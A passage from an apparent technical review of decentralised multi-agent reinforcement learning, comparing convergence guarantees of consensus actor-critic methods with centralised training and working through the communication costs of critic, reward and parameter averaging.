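Getting within ε of the remaining errors takes about 1/ε policy updates with about N/ε² steps each, so total samples grow as ε⁻³. Halving ε therefore requires eight times as much data. This exponent isn't directly comparable with Luo and Li's ε⁻², because their ε refers to the squared gradient.

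The ε⁻³ count also assumes that network depth grows roughly as ε^(−1/4) as ε shrinks. With a fixed depth, each critic would need on the order of ε⁻⁴ training steps per policy update, and some error would remain however much the agents trained and communicated, because averaging neural networks is inexact. Doubling the depth cuts the term for this error in the bound about 45-fold, while doubling the width raises it by 2%.

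The bound on incomplete averaging is too loose for planning. It is multiplied by 1 − ηᴺ⁻¹ each round, where η is the smallest weight in the mixing matrix. On a ring of twenty agents with weights of one third, the bound implies that a hundredfold reduction would take more than five billion rounds, while actual averaging takes 139.

### How global the guarantee is

The last error in the table matters most. It measures how well a weighted sum of the gradients ∇ log πⁱ can represent the advantage of a joint action. Each of these gradients depends on only one agent's action, so the sum can't represent a reward for matching a teammate's choice. Larger networks don't remove this limit, although Zhang, Oh and colleagues expect the error to be small because neural networks are good at approximating functions.

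Suppose both agents in the two-agent game choose action a 10% of the time, so the team earns 0.83 on average. If both chose a, the team would earn 2, an advantage of 1.17. The weighted sum used in the theorem gives −1.26. The error of 2.43 exceeds the highest reward in the game, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agents settling on b. The guarantee is more informative in tasks where the agents' contributions are close to additive.

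The same reservation applies to earlier global guarantees for natural actor-critic methods, which rescale each policy step by how much it changes the action probabilities. With linear critics, Luo and Li's version needs about ε⁻⁶ samples, and an earlier method that trains the critic longer between policy updates needs about ε⁻³.

The 2025 theorem also requires every change in a policy's parameters to alter its behaviour by some minimum amount. Nearly deterministic policies violate this condition. ReLU networks also violate it, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. Exempting parameter changes that don't affect the output would probably fix the problem for ReLU networks, but not for nearly deterministic policies.

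The printed algorithm also doesn't match the proof. The proof uses the average TD error of a joint action as that action's advantage, which is correct for errors computed from state values, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The algorithm instead uses r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) with the sign reversed, which averages to zero for every joint action when the critic is exact. In a one-step task with fixed rewards, for example, an exact critic predicts the reward of each joint action perfectly, so the TD error is always zero and the policies stop improving, however bad they are. An implementation should therefore use a state-value critic for the policy update. The printed version may have worked in experiments because its critics were still learning.

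Those experiments support parts of the theory. Zhang, Oh and colleagues trained two agents to cover landmarks on a 13-by-5 grid and repeated each run 100 times. More averaging and deeper networks improved the results, while width made little difference. The benefit of averaging is puzzling because, as described, the agents receive the same reward, see the full state and start from the same critic, so their critics should be identical without any messages.

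A second experiment tested the method on language-model alignment. Three copies of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, each learned to give answers that scored well with a different reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The copies averaged their critics over 20 rounds. Every conversation began with "how do I threaten others?" and lasted three turns, with another language model combining the answers and writing the next prompt. All three copies' rewards rose, which suggests that agents with separate reward models can train together. However, the experiment is a poor test of the global guarantee because it used only one opening question and the optimum is unknown.

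The main results for consensus methods all assume that every agent sees the full state:

| Result | What it guarantees | Rate | Critics | Other important conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2018) | Policies settle near a stationary point | None | Linear | Slower actor |
| Qu and colleagues (2019) | A stationary point of a substitute loss | O(1/T) | Smooth, nonlinear | Stored experience; growing batches |
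| Grosnit and colleagues (2021) | Convergence for deterministic policies | None | Linear | Slower actor; the off-policy version ignores later rewards |
| Luo and Li (2022) | A small average squared gradient | About ε⁻² samples | Linear | Fixed mixing matrix with rows and columns that sum to one |
| Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025) | A reward near the global optimum | O(1/T) policy updates; about ε⁻³ samples | Deep | Nearly additive advantages; state-value TD errors |

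### Central training by the same standard

Centralised training doesn't in itself give stronger guarantees. Fully centralised control avoids the trap in the two-agent game because a single policy can shift probability directly to the joint action in which both agents choose a. Zhang, Shi and colleagues cite a proof that policy gradients reach the global optimum in this single-agent setting. But CTDE gives each agent its own policy, so J(p, q) keeps the same shape. Even with a perfect central critic, agents that start below one third end up choosing b.

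Parameter consensus and CTDE also have matching sample rates. If every agent puts a weight of 1/N on every critic, including its own, one round of averaging has the same effect as a central trainer. Luo and Li's theorem includes this case, so CTDE with linear critics also needs about ε⁻² samples. A sparse network increases the constants, sometimes by a lot, but not the exponent.

Most commonly used deep CTDE methods lack comparable proofs. MADDPG and MAPPO use neural critics, for which convergence is uncertain even with one agent, and VDN and QMIX can't represent some team values. There may be good practical reasons to choose MAPPO over a deep consensus method, but doing so doesn't provide a general convergence guarantee.

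HAPPO, in which agents update their policies one after another, is a partial exception. Kuba and colleagues start from an exact way to split the team's advantage:

A(s, a) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aᴺ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ)

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. In the idealised method, each agent in turn maximises its expected term minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always score zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so the team's expected reward never falls.

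In the earlier example where the reward is the product of two numbers, the second agent now accounts for the first agent's change. It increases its own number by 1 instead of decreasing it, and the reward rises from 0.19 to 0.94.

If the agents update in random order and every order can occur, the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes a common reward, a fully visible state, exact advantages and exact maximisation at each turn. The 2023 paper on heterogeneous agents extends it to HAPPO's clipped objective, but still assumes exact calculations. Training with neural critics and limited data provides neither exact advantages nor exact maximisation. Both agents choosing b is a Nash equilibrium, so HAPPO can end there too.

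Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that a strong entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can restore global convergence, but the guarantee is for the objective that includes the bonus. In the two-agent game, a bonus with a weight of 0.75 leaves a single maximum, where each agent chooses action a about 91% of the time. The team then earns 1.66, more than at the poor equilibrium but less than the optimum of 2. Reducing the bonus from there would lead the agents to the optimum in this game, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

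### When agents see only part of the state

A stationary point guarantees less under partial observability. According to Zhang, Shi and colleagues, the gradient can be zero even though one agent could do better by changing its policy alone. The gradient averages over situations that the agent can't tell apart, weighted by how often they currently occur. A larger change in behaviour would alter those frequencies, so it could increase the agent's return even though a small change doesn't.

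Their own algorithm doesn't require global information, and they prove that it reaches an approximate stationary point after a finite number of samples. Each agent uses data from agents up to k links away, on the assumption that influence fades with distance. Ignoring everyone further away changes the action-values by at most

r_max ρ^(k+1) / (1 − ρ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ρ, which must be below 1, limits how strongly an agent and its neighbours together affect its next state. If r_max is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the limit is 0.125 for three links and halves with each further one. The assumption suits a long chain of loosely connected machines better than robots pushing the same crate.

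In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025) instead have agents estimate the state together. Each agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. It updates this belief from its own observation, then combines it with its neighbours' beliefs. The agents do this once per learning step and use the belief instead of the state as input to the policy and critic. Performance can approach that of agents who know the state if the state changes slowly, so the method suits slowly changing sensor networks better than fast-moving robots. It also needs a finite set of states and a model of how likely each observation is in each state.

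### One-way links, lost messages and delays

Metropolis weights need links that work in both directions. *Distributed TD Tracking with Linear Function Approximation over Directed Communication Networks* (Yang, Zhao and Liu, 2026) removes this requirement with a push–pull method. Such methods use one mixing matrix, whose rows sum to one, for the parameters an agent pulls in, and another, whose columns sum to one, for the corrections it pushes out. With shrinking learning rates, the error falls as O(1/T), comparable to the rate for a single agent. The theorem covers only linear critics that evaluate fixed policies, so it doesn't show that the policies improve.

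The 2018 theorem allows links to fail at random. If both neighbours skip an exchange whenever either message is lost, the total stays the same and averaging only becomes slower. On the ring of four, if each link independently fails half the time, the typical disagreement takes about 16 rounds to fall a hundredfold, compared with 5 on a reliable ring. The conditions on one-way losses described earlier are stricter. A robot would violate them if its transmitter tended to fail when the robot was performing badly.

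None of the results in the table covers messages that arrive late. If the mixing matrix is balanced, a fixed delay does little harm to the result of plain averaging, because every agent's contribution still counts equally, but it can slow agreement considerably. If neighbours' values on the ring of four always arrive one round late, reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes about 23 rounds. The learning rate must then be lower too, or the critics will drift apart between exchanges. Variable delays are riskier because an agent may use one message twice and miss another, which changes the total as a one-way loss does.

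## Counting what each scheme sends

Convergence theorems usually measure communication in rounds, but in one round each agent can send a single number or an entire neural network. Whether consensus communicates more efficiently than a central trainer therefore depends on the size of the messages, as well as which machine handles them and how long they take.

### Rounds, numbers and bits

Chen and colleagues report that their agents exchange parameters about 95% less often than agents that always communicate with everyone. Because this figure counts exchanges regardless of their size, it would be the same for networks of a thousand parameters or a million. It also excludes the observations and actions that each agent shares with about half of its neighbours at every step. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts each number sent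 as one message, which is a much smaller unit.

Which scheme communicates less can depend on whether we count exchanges or the numbers sent. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has wireless devices average only their rewards, so each exchange carries one number. This method needs on the order of ε⁻² exchanges to reach an error of ε, while an earlier method that averages critics needs only about log(1/ε). But the earlier method sends all d parameters of a critic in each exchange, or about d log(1/ε) numbers in total. If d is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, critic averaging sends 2,300 numbers and reward averaging sends 100. At an ε of 0.01, critic averaging sends fewer, with 4,600 against 10,000. These counts ignore constant factors, so the error at which the ranking changes is only approximate.

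Numbers also differ in how many bits they take. Neural networks commonly use 32 bits per parameter, while *Imitation Learning based Alternative Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) counts 64 bits for a position and only 3 for an agent's place in a team of eight. Very short messages waste capacity on addressing. A 4-byte reward sent over the internet protocols IPv4 and UDP needs 28 bytes of headers, which makes the packet eight times the size of the reward. Sending a thousand rewards together reduces this overhead to about 2%.

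### Three cost formulas

Suppose N agents each collect T transitions of d numbers between updates. Each policy has P parameters and each critic has C. The network has L links, agent i is hᵢ links from the trainer, and the agents use K rounds of averaging per update.

| Scheme | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|
| Central trainer | (h₁ + … + h_N)(Td + P) |
| Critic consensus | 2LKC |
| Reward consensus | 2LKT |

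The first formula covers the data sent to the trainer and the separate policy sent back to each agent. A number that crosses three links counts three times because three machines transmit it. The consensus formulas include a factor of 2 because every link carries a message in each direction.

Published comparisons often count less than this. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, and Oh and colleagues both count what the agents upload but leave out what the trainer sends back, which favours centralised training. On the other hand, Oh and colleagues count each agent's last M observations and actions as sent to the trainer at every learning step, although a trainer that stored earlier data would need only the newest ones.

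Their count of consensus rounds is also too low. They use

K = 0.5 log(1/ε) / log(1/λ₂)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix, and describe ε as the root mean squared error relative to its starting value. With a fixed mixing matrix, this many rounds reduces the squared error to ε, and reducing its root to ε takes twice as many. On a ring of twenty with their ε of 0.005, the difference is between 80 and 160 rounds.

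### Twenty agents on a ring

In one example, twenty agents each record 1,000 transitions per update. Each transition has 23 numbers, with 20 for the observation, two for the action and one for the reward. The critic has 100,000 parameters and each policy has 20,000.

A separate trainer with a direct link to every agent receives 20 × 1,000 × 23 = 460,000 numbers and sends back 20 × 20,000 = 400,000. If one agent on a ring is the trainer instead, the other nineteen are between one and ten links away, and their distances add up to 100 links. Relaying the data takes 2.3 million transmissions, and relaying the policies takes 2.0 million.

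The ring has twenty links, so one round of critic consensus takes 2 × 20 × 100,000 = 4 million transmissions. One round of reward consensus takes 40,000. In the table, a machine's load is everything it sends and receives.

| Scheme | Total numbers sent | Load on the busiest machine | Total at 32 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer with direct links | 860,000 | 860,000 | 3.4 MB |
| Trainer on the ring | 4.3 million | 817,000 | 17.2 MB |
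| Critic consensus, 1 round | 4.0 million | 400,000 | 16 MB |
| Critic consensus, 5 rounds | 20 million | 2.0 million | 80 MB |
| Reward consensus, 5 rounds | 200,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 MB |
| Reward consensus, 139 rounds | 5.56 million | 556,000 | 22.2 MB |

Consensus removes the central bottleneck, since every agent on the ring carries the same load. But with five rounds of critic consensus, each agent's load is more than twice what the trainer would have handled. Total traffic is nearly five times that of relaying everything to one agent, and 23 times that of sending it over direct links.

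Reward consensus sends very little data if five rounds are enough, but on this ring five rounds leave 85% of the slowest-fading disagreement. Reducing that disagreement a hundredfold takes the 139 rounds calculated earlier, and relaying all the data to a trainer would then require less communication. Critics need fewer rounds per update than this suggests, because they carry over from one update to the next and the averaging continues where it stopped, whereas reward averaging has to start again with each new batch.

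On a reliable ring, the agents could compute an average with fewer transmissions than repeated averaging needs. They could pass a running total around the ring and then pass the result back, which takes 38 transmissions of each number. Every agent would have the exact average reward for each step after 38,000 transmissions, fewer than in one round of consensus. However, a single broken link interrupts the process.

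The table also favours the two kinds of consensus because it assumes that the agents already see whatever their critics need. If the agents have to share their observations and actions, as the 2018 algorithms by Zhang and colleagues can require, 22 of the 23 numbers in each transition must reach all nineteen teammates. On the ring, that takes 20 × 19 × 22,000 = 8.36 million transmissions per update before any averaging, nearly twice the trainer's total on the ring.

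Gao, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks*, leave similar communication out of their count. Their agents control voltage equipment on a simulated power grid. Neighbours exchange their networks' outputs for 16 sampled time steps, about 48 numbers per message, rather than network weights. Gao and colleagues plot reward against the amount of data sent, which is more informative than plotting it against rounds, and their messages stay the same size as the grid grows. But every agent must also know the state of the whole grid, and the plots don't include that data, which is about 250 numbers per time step on the largest of the three test grids.

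### Where the order flips

The next table changes one quantity at a time in the twenty-agent example and shows the value of each at which five rounds of critic consensus send as much data as centralised training.

| Quantity | Consensus is cheaper than direct links if it is | Consensus is cheaper than a trainer on the ring if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Critic parameters | Below 4,300 | Below 21,500 |
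| Transitions per agent per update | Above 42,600 | Above 7,830 |
| Numbers per transition | Above 980 | Above 180 |
| Number of agents | Never | Above about 93 |

Consensus therefore suits agents that gather a lot of data and learn small critics. Camera images easily exceed 980 numbers per transition, although a critic that processes them also tends to be larger. Waiting for a larger batch gives the critics more time to drift apart.

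The break-even point of 93 agents is misleading because it assumes five rounds of consensus at every ring size. With five rounds, the amount sent by consensus grows with N, while the amount sent by relaying to one agent on a ring grows with N². But the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy also grows with N². At 93 agents, reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes about 3,000 rounds. For accurate averaging, the amount sent by critic consensus therefore grows with N³, so centralised training compares more favourably as the ring gets larger.

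Long-distance links speed up averaging, but they also shorten the routes to a trainer. If all twenty agents are linked to one another, a single round gives the exact average but takes 38 million transmissions. Using one of the agents as the trainer would take 817,000.

Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that CTDE sends less when every agent has a direct link to the trainer. They argue that their own method scales better on a long line of agents, where the communication needed to relay data to a trainer grows with N². In their method, agents pass summaries of their observations from neighbour to neighbour at every step and also average part of their networks. But Shaik and colleagues plot this method with N/2 hops per step, so its total communication across the line also grows with N².

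On the ring of twenty, ten hops with summaries of 128 numbers (the width of the method's hidden layers) would take 51,200 transmissions per step, compared with 2,300 for relaying the raw transitions to a trainer. A single hop would take 5,120 and may be enough for some tasks. In two difficult StarCraft scenarios with short-range communication, Shaik and colleagues' agents won 77.1% and 90.6% of games with one hop, and 83.8% and 93.1% with N hops. The agents must also keep exchanging summaries after training, whereas CTDE agents usually send nothing at that stage.

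All these comparisons are per update. A scheme that sends half as much per update but needs three times as many updates to reach the same reward sends 1.5 times as much in total.

### Wireless channels and slow neighbours

The time an update takes depends on how many machines can transmit at once. Suppose each link on the ring is a separate cable that carries 10 megabits per second in each direction. All the agents can then send their critics simultaneously, and five rounds take 1.6 seconds. Relaying to a trainer takes about 1.4 seconds, because the cables next to the trainer carry most of the traffic. Consensus therefore takes only slightly longer, although it sends almost five times as much data.

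If the agents take turns on one shared wireless channel of the same speed, the time again depends on the total data sent. Relaying takes about 14 seconds and critic consensus takes 64. Broadcasting cuts consensus to 32 seconds, since one transmission can reach both neighbours. If all twenty agents are within range of one another, each can broadcast its critic once, which gives everyone the exact average in 6.4 seconds. A trainer within range of everyone needs 2.8 seconds, or about 1.5 if all the agents use the same policy and the trainer broadcasts it once.

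Shaik and colleagues model transmission energy as growing with distance to a power between 2 and 4, which matters for battery-powered agents. Sending directly to a trainer ten link-lengths away would then take between 100 and 10,000 times as much energy as sending to a neighbour. This is a good argument against long-range transmission, but it doesn't rule out a central trainer, because relaying the message through neighbours would take only ten times as much energy as a single short link.

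Training traffic can also delay a team's other messages. In *COORP*, Deng, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied five robots that shared a Wi-Fi channel while training with a leader. Control messages were a few kilobytes each, while training messages were tens or hundreds of megabytes. With standard Wi-Fi prioritisation, the robots missed their reaction deadline 53.9% of the time. Deng and colleagues reduced this to 8.8%, mainly by making the robots take turns sending training data and holding that data back when a control message was due. Critic consensus would create the same kind of competition for the channel, because every robot would send large messages in every round.

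Many small rounds can be slow even when they carry little data. Suppose each round adds 5 milliseconds of delay. If the twenty agents average their rewards after every step, 139 rounds at each of 1,000 steps add up to nearly 12 minutes of waiting. Averaging the rewards for all 1,000 steps in one batch sends the same numbers in about a second.

A synchronised round also takes as long as its slowest agent. If each agent has a 5% chance of being late, the chance that at least one of twenty is late is 64% in a single round and over 99% across five. A central trainer also has to wait for the slowest upload, but only once per update. *The Gradient Convergence Bound of Federated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Communication* (2021) lets agents continue without waiting for every neighbour, which can shorten training but makes delays variable, with the risks described earlier.

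### What measurements exist

Nobody seems to have published measurements comparing the network traffic of a central trainer and parameter consensus on the same multi-agent task. Measurements of training time are not a substitute. *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, found that training times doubled when the number of communicating agents doubled, but the agents trained in a simulator.

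The closest hardware evidence comes from supervised learning. In *Demo*, Feng, Huber and colleagues (2025) connected three Raspberry Pi computers and an NVIDIA Jetson Nano by Ethernet and trained image classifiers for ten rounds.

| Network | Traffic per device | Sum over the four devices |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 30 MB at the centre, 10 MB at each of the others | 60 MB |
| Ring | 20 MB | 80 MB |
| Every pair linked | 30 MB | 120 MB |

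The ring reduced the load on the busiest device by a third but increased the total load by a third. All the devices exchanged models of the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of the network's shape. It doesn't test whether to send models or raw experience. Energy use varied little between networks, from about 1,250 to 1,400 joules.

Alliche, Da Silva Barros and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of Control Signalling onto Distributed Learning-based Packet Routing*, ran a packet-level simulation of a network whose routers learned where to forward data. When neighbouring routers sent each other copies of their neural networks, they learned routes close to those of a planner with full knowledge, but the extra traffic was about 150% of the useful traffic. Sending only predicted delays added about 10% and performed barely better than always taking the shortest path. The routers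 used their neighbours' networks without averaging them, so these percentages don't apply directly to parameter consensus. Alliche and colleagues also note that earlier work on centrally trained routers had not analysed the overhead of collecting the data and distributing the models.

A central trainer may need very little bandwidth for slow-moving data from simple sensors. *CALF* (2026), which tested learned policies over real Wi-Fi, puts the traffic for simple control tasks at 2–3 kilobytes per second per device, with 50 control steps per second. At that step rate, each agent in the twenty-agent example would produce 4.6 kilobytes of experience per second, but would have to send 200 kilobytes per second for five rounds of critic consensus every 1,000 steps. In the Wi-Fi tests, lost packets and irregular delays also harmed performance at least as much as constant delay, so a team should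 measure these on its own network as well as counting bytes.

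## Sending less

Parameter consensus uses a lot of bandwidth when agents frequently exchange the parameters of large neural networks. They can reduce this traffic by communicating less often or sending smaller messages. Either change can slow learning or leave the agents' parameters further apart, so the question is how much traffic a team can cut before it needs noticeably more training experience.

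### Larger batches between rounds

Averaging parameters after every environment step, as in the 2018 algorithms, wastes communication because a single step gives a very noisy estimate of how the critic should change. Agents can handle the noise by making many small updates, with a round of parameter averaging after each. Alternatively, each agent can average the estimates from a batch of steps and make one large update, followed by one round of parameter averaging. Both approaches need a similar amount of experience, but the second needs far fewer rounds.

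Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used batches for both the critic and the policy. All their agents see the full state, but each sees only its own actions and rewards. One policy update works as follows:

1. The agents update their linear critics K times. Each update uses a new batch of B environment steps and one round of averaging.
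2. They average the critics over several more rounds without learning, which removes most of the remaining disagreement.
3. They act for another batch and average the rewards from each step over several rounds.
4. Each agent moves its policy along the batch average of δ ∇ log πⁱ, where the TD error δ uses the averaged reward.

After T policy updates, the average squared gradient is at most of order

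1/T + 1/B + cᴷ + approximation error

where c is below 1 and the extra averaging rounds grow in line with K. To bring the first three terms down to ε, T and B must grow as 1/ε, but K only as log(1/ε). Ignoring logarithms, the team needs about ε⁻² environment steps and ε⁻¹ rounds. Halving ε therefore quadruples the experience but only doubles the rounds.

Batching reduces the number of rounds more than the amount of data. In step 3, each message contains one reward for every environment step in the batch, so the number of rewards sent still grows as ε⁻². Only the critic traffic falls to about dε⁻¹ numbers, where d is the number of critic parameters. Batching therefore helps most when the critic is large or when each round has a long delay.

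The same paper gives a natural actor-critic version, which aims at the global optimum. It needs about ε⁻³ environment steps but still only ε⁻¹ communication rounds, because the batch size grows as ε⁻². The number of rewards it sends grows as ε⁻³.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested policy batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 steps on a ring of six agents. With larger batches, the agents reached a high reward with fewer communication rounds and less experience. Each policy update took 65 rounds, or one round for every 9 environment steps with the smallest batch and one for every 38 with the largest.

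The state-value algorithm from 2018 barely improved when it averaged after every step. It did better with batches of 100, but still much worse than the new method with the same batch size, so batching was only part of the improvement. The older algorithm's model of the team reward was off by more than 100% on average, while averaging the actual rewards gave errors of at most about 0.01%. The new method also updated its critic many times per policy update.

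### Several critic steps per round

A batch produces only one change to the critic. Agents can instead update their critics after every environment step and average them only every H steps. *Sample and Communication Efficient Fully Decentralized MARL Policy Evaluation* (Hairi, Zhang and Liu, 2024) analyses this approach for linear critics that evaluate a fixed policy.

Each agent learns from its own rewards between averaging rounds, so the critics drift apart. In the earlier example of a ring of four, agent 1 always earns 8, the others earn nothing, and the correct value is 2. The table shows where the critics settle after each round.

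| Learning rate | Steps per round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.59 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

Drift depends roughly on the product of the learning rate β and the number of steps H, so ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 cause almost the same drift as one step at 0.1.

The product βH limits how much communication the agents can skip. Drift adds a term of order (βH)² to the critics' squared error, so βH can be at most about √ε. The learning rate β has to be about ε to keep the noise down, so the agents can take at most about ε⁻¹ᐟ² steps per round. Since the critics need about ε⁻¹ steps in total, they need at least about ε⁻¹ᐟ² rounds.

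Hairi and colleagues compared local steps with averaging after every step and with batching, using twenty agents in a ring and an artificial problem with ten states. With 50 steps per round, local steps and batching both converged within 200 rounds, while averaging after every step had not converged after 400. With 100 steps per round, local steps needed the fewest rounds.

With 200 or 250 local steps per round, the error fell quickly at first but then levelled off at a higher value than with fewer steps and fluctuated more. Larger batches slowed convergence but lowered the final error. A team could therefore start with many local steps per round and reduce the number, or the learning rate, once progress stalls.

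The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. For this ring, the theorem requires βH to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas the test with 50 steps used 0.25. The limit is low because the proof uses a very pessimistic estimate of how fast averaging works, as does the global guarantee for deep critics.

In a second test, nine agents moved at random among nine landmarks while their critics learned to evaluate this behaviour. With 20 local steps per round, the critics converged in about 250 rounds. They needed more than 500 with either batching or averaging after every step. Neither this test nor the first trained a policy. Neural critics may tolerate fewer local steps than linear ones, because averaging their parameters becomes less accurate as they diverge.

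### When a logarithmic number of rounds is enough

Evaluating a fixed policy can take even fewer rounds. Chen, Zhou and Chen (2021) proved in *Multi-Agent Off-Policy TD Learning* that about log(1/ε) rounds of critic averaging are enough to reach a target error ε. With large batches, the noise is low enough for a constant learning rate, and every update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 10%, 44 updates reduce the error a hundredfold and 88 reduce it ten-thousandfold. A few extra rounds at the end bring the critics into agreement.

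The table compares the results for fixed policies, ignoring logarithmic factors except where they are the whole rate.

| Method | Reward | Environment steps | Rounds of critic averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging after every step | Long-run average | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻¹ |
| Batching | Long-run average | ε⁻³ᐟ² | ε⁻¹ᐟ² |
| Local steps | Long-run average | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻¹ᐟ² |
| Batching, off-policy | Discounted | ε⁻¹ | log(1/ε) |

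The first three rows come from the comparison by Hairi and colleagues, in which local steps beat batching. The last row shows that this ranking doesn't hold for every objective and algorithm. A full actor-critic method needs more rounds because its policies keep changing. In the method of Chen, Zhou and colleagues, each critic evaluation takes about log(1/ε) rounds, and the agents must repeat this evaluation for each of about ε⁻¹ policy updates.

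The 2021 method is off-policy, which means that the agents can evaluate one set of policies using data collected with another. To correct for the difference, each agent computes an importance ratio: the probability of its action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The critic needs the product of all the agents' ratios. Averaging can supply it, because

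ρ = exp( N × average of log ρⁱ )

where ρⁱ is agent i's ratio and N is the number of agents. But the multiplication by N magnifies small errors. With ten agents, an error of 0.05 in the average changes the estimated product by a factor of about 1.65.

In a test with ten agents, one round of averaging for the ratios made learning diverge, while more than five rounds worked as well as the exact product. Averaging the ratios also adds communication. It takes about log²(1/ε) rounds, and in each round an agent sends one number for every step in the batch. The total number of ratios sent therefore grows slightly faster than ε⁻¹, even though the critics need few rounds.

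Maity, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained similarly slow growth in communication for Q-learning in *Variance-Reduced Q-Learning over Static and Time-Varying Networks*. They divide training into long epochs, and during each one every agent collects data for its next update while the network averages the results from the previous epoch. After each of N agents has sampled every state-action pair T times, the error is of order 1/√(NT), so together they learn as much as one agent with N times the data. The number of communication rounds grows only as log²(NT), even if the links change over time.

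Logarithmic growth can still require many communication rounds. For twenty agents on a ring, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1, 100,000 samples would require about 40,000 rounds and ten million samples about 66,000, so the saving becomes large only in long training runs. Each round also involves sending a full table of action-values.

Each agent samples its own copy of the same problem, and no agent's actions affect another agent's copy, so the result doesn't cover agents that share an environment.

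### Learning when and with whom to average

Agents on a fixed schedule communicate even when an exchange isn't worth making. Chen, Li and Zhang, whose policy-consensus method was described earlier, let each agent learn which exchanges are worthwhile using a two-level bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours those that work well.

After every episode, the upper level decides whether to average parameters. If so, the lower level picks one other agent, and the two parameter sets get equal weight. Both levels then learn from how the next episode's total reward compares with the average over recent episodes. To discourage communication, the upper level gives good results less weight and bad results more if the agent has averaged parameters often in recent episodes.

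In tasks with 15 and 30 agents, the probability of averaging fell from about 50% early in training to less than 10%. This produced the 95% reduction in exchanges mentioned earlier. The agents still did about as well as fully communicating agents in several tasks, and in almost all of them they did significantly better than agents that communicated equally often but at random.

Another comparison, with 15 agents, varied only the rule for averaging parameters. The bandit did better than full communication in the predator–prey task, about as well in the pushing task, and no better than choosing partners at random in the navigation task. The predator–prey result fits the earlier finding that averaging policies across all agents can make performance worse, so communicating less may also improve learning.

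Chen, Li and Zhang also tried a simpler rule, in which each agent averaged with the teammate whose critic differed most from its own. This did about as well as choosing a teammate at random in all three tasks. Each agent could compare its critic only with the last copies it had received, which were probably out of date because there were so few exchanges.

With the bandit, agents still have to share observations and actions. If rewards are private, they also have to average their episode totals, or each will favour exchanges that help only itself. This adds just one number per agent per episode in each round. Both agents in a pair should update their parameters. If only the one that started the exchange does so, the team's average changes, as it does when a message is lost in one direction.

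### Rewards instead of parameters

Instead of sending their networks, agents can share only their rewards and average them. Each agent then trains its own critic on the team's average reward. Oh and colleagues used this method for wireless devices that share a channel and must decide when to transmit. If two devices transmit at once, their packets collide and both have to try again. A device's reward is higher when less time has passed since its last successful transmission and when it has fewer packets in its queue.

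They compare the numbers sent per learning step using two formulas:

central critic: N [ M(Dₒ + Dₐ) + Dᵣ ]

reward consensus: N k G Dᵣ

Here N is the number of devices, M is how many past steps the critic uses, and Dₒ, Dₐ and Dᵣ are the sizes of an observation, an action and a reward. Each device has k neighbours and averages over G rounds.

In the experiment, each of four devices observed five numbers and used a history of four steps. The first formula gives 4 × (4 × 6 + 1) = 100 numbers. With two neighbours per device and three rounds, the second gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 24. But the first formula includes the repeated histories criticised earlier. Without them, the central critic needs only 28 numbers, so the saving falls from 76 numbers to 4.

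The devices performed almost equally well with either method. Average throughput over 20 runs was 57.7 megabits per second with reward consensus and 58.1 with CTDE, a difference smaller than the reported variation. The best method without learning reached 50.0. Delays, collisions and fairness were also nearly the same for the two learning methods. Reward consensus converged in fewer episodes, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the smaller input of the local critics.

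This was a favourable test for reward consensus. Each device could work out how long the others had been waiting by listening to the receiver's acknowledgements, so a local critic lacked little information besides the others' queue lengths. The network was also tiny. Three rounds leave 1/27 of the disagreement on a ring of four, but can leave 90% on a ring of twenty. Each mixing weight was 1/(number of neighbours + 1), which treats all rewards equally only if every device has the same number of neighbours.

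The theory says little about why the method worked. The theorem about critics requires the number of rounds per learning step to grow as ε⁻¹, because the proof allows early errors to grow exponentially during training. The theorem about policies bounds the squared gradient by several terms, the last of which is

72 N ( r_max + (1 + γ) R_w )²

where r_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and R_w is a constant that appears to limit the critics' predictions. More training or more averaging doesn't reduce this term. With four devices and rewards of up to 1, it is at least 288, even if R_w is zero.

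The expression in brackets is the largest TD error that a critic with such predictions could produce. If R_w also covers the true values, and the gradients of log πⁱ have norm at most 1, the squared gradient cannot exceed N times the square of that error. The last term is 72 times this limit, so the bound would hold even for untrained policies. Oh and colleagues describe the result as convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but under these conditions the neighbourhood includes every policy.

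The bound by Chen, Zhou and colleagues has no such term, but their agents average critics as well as rewards. A team that wants small messages and a useful guarantee could use that method with a small linear critic.

### Sending only when something has changed

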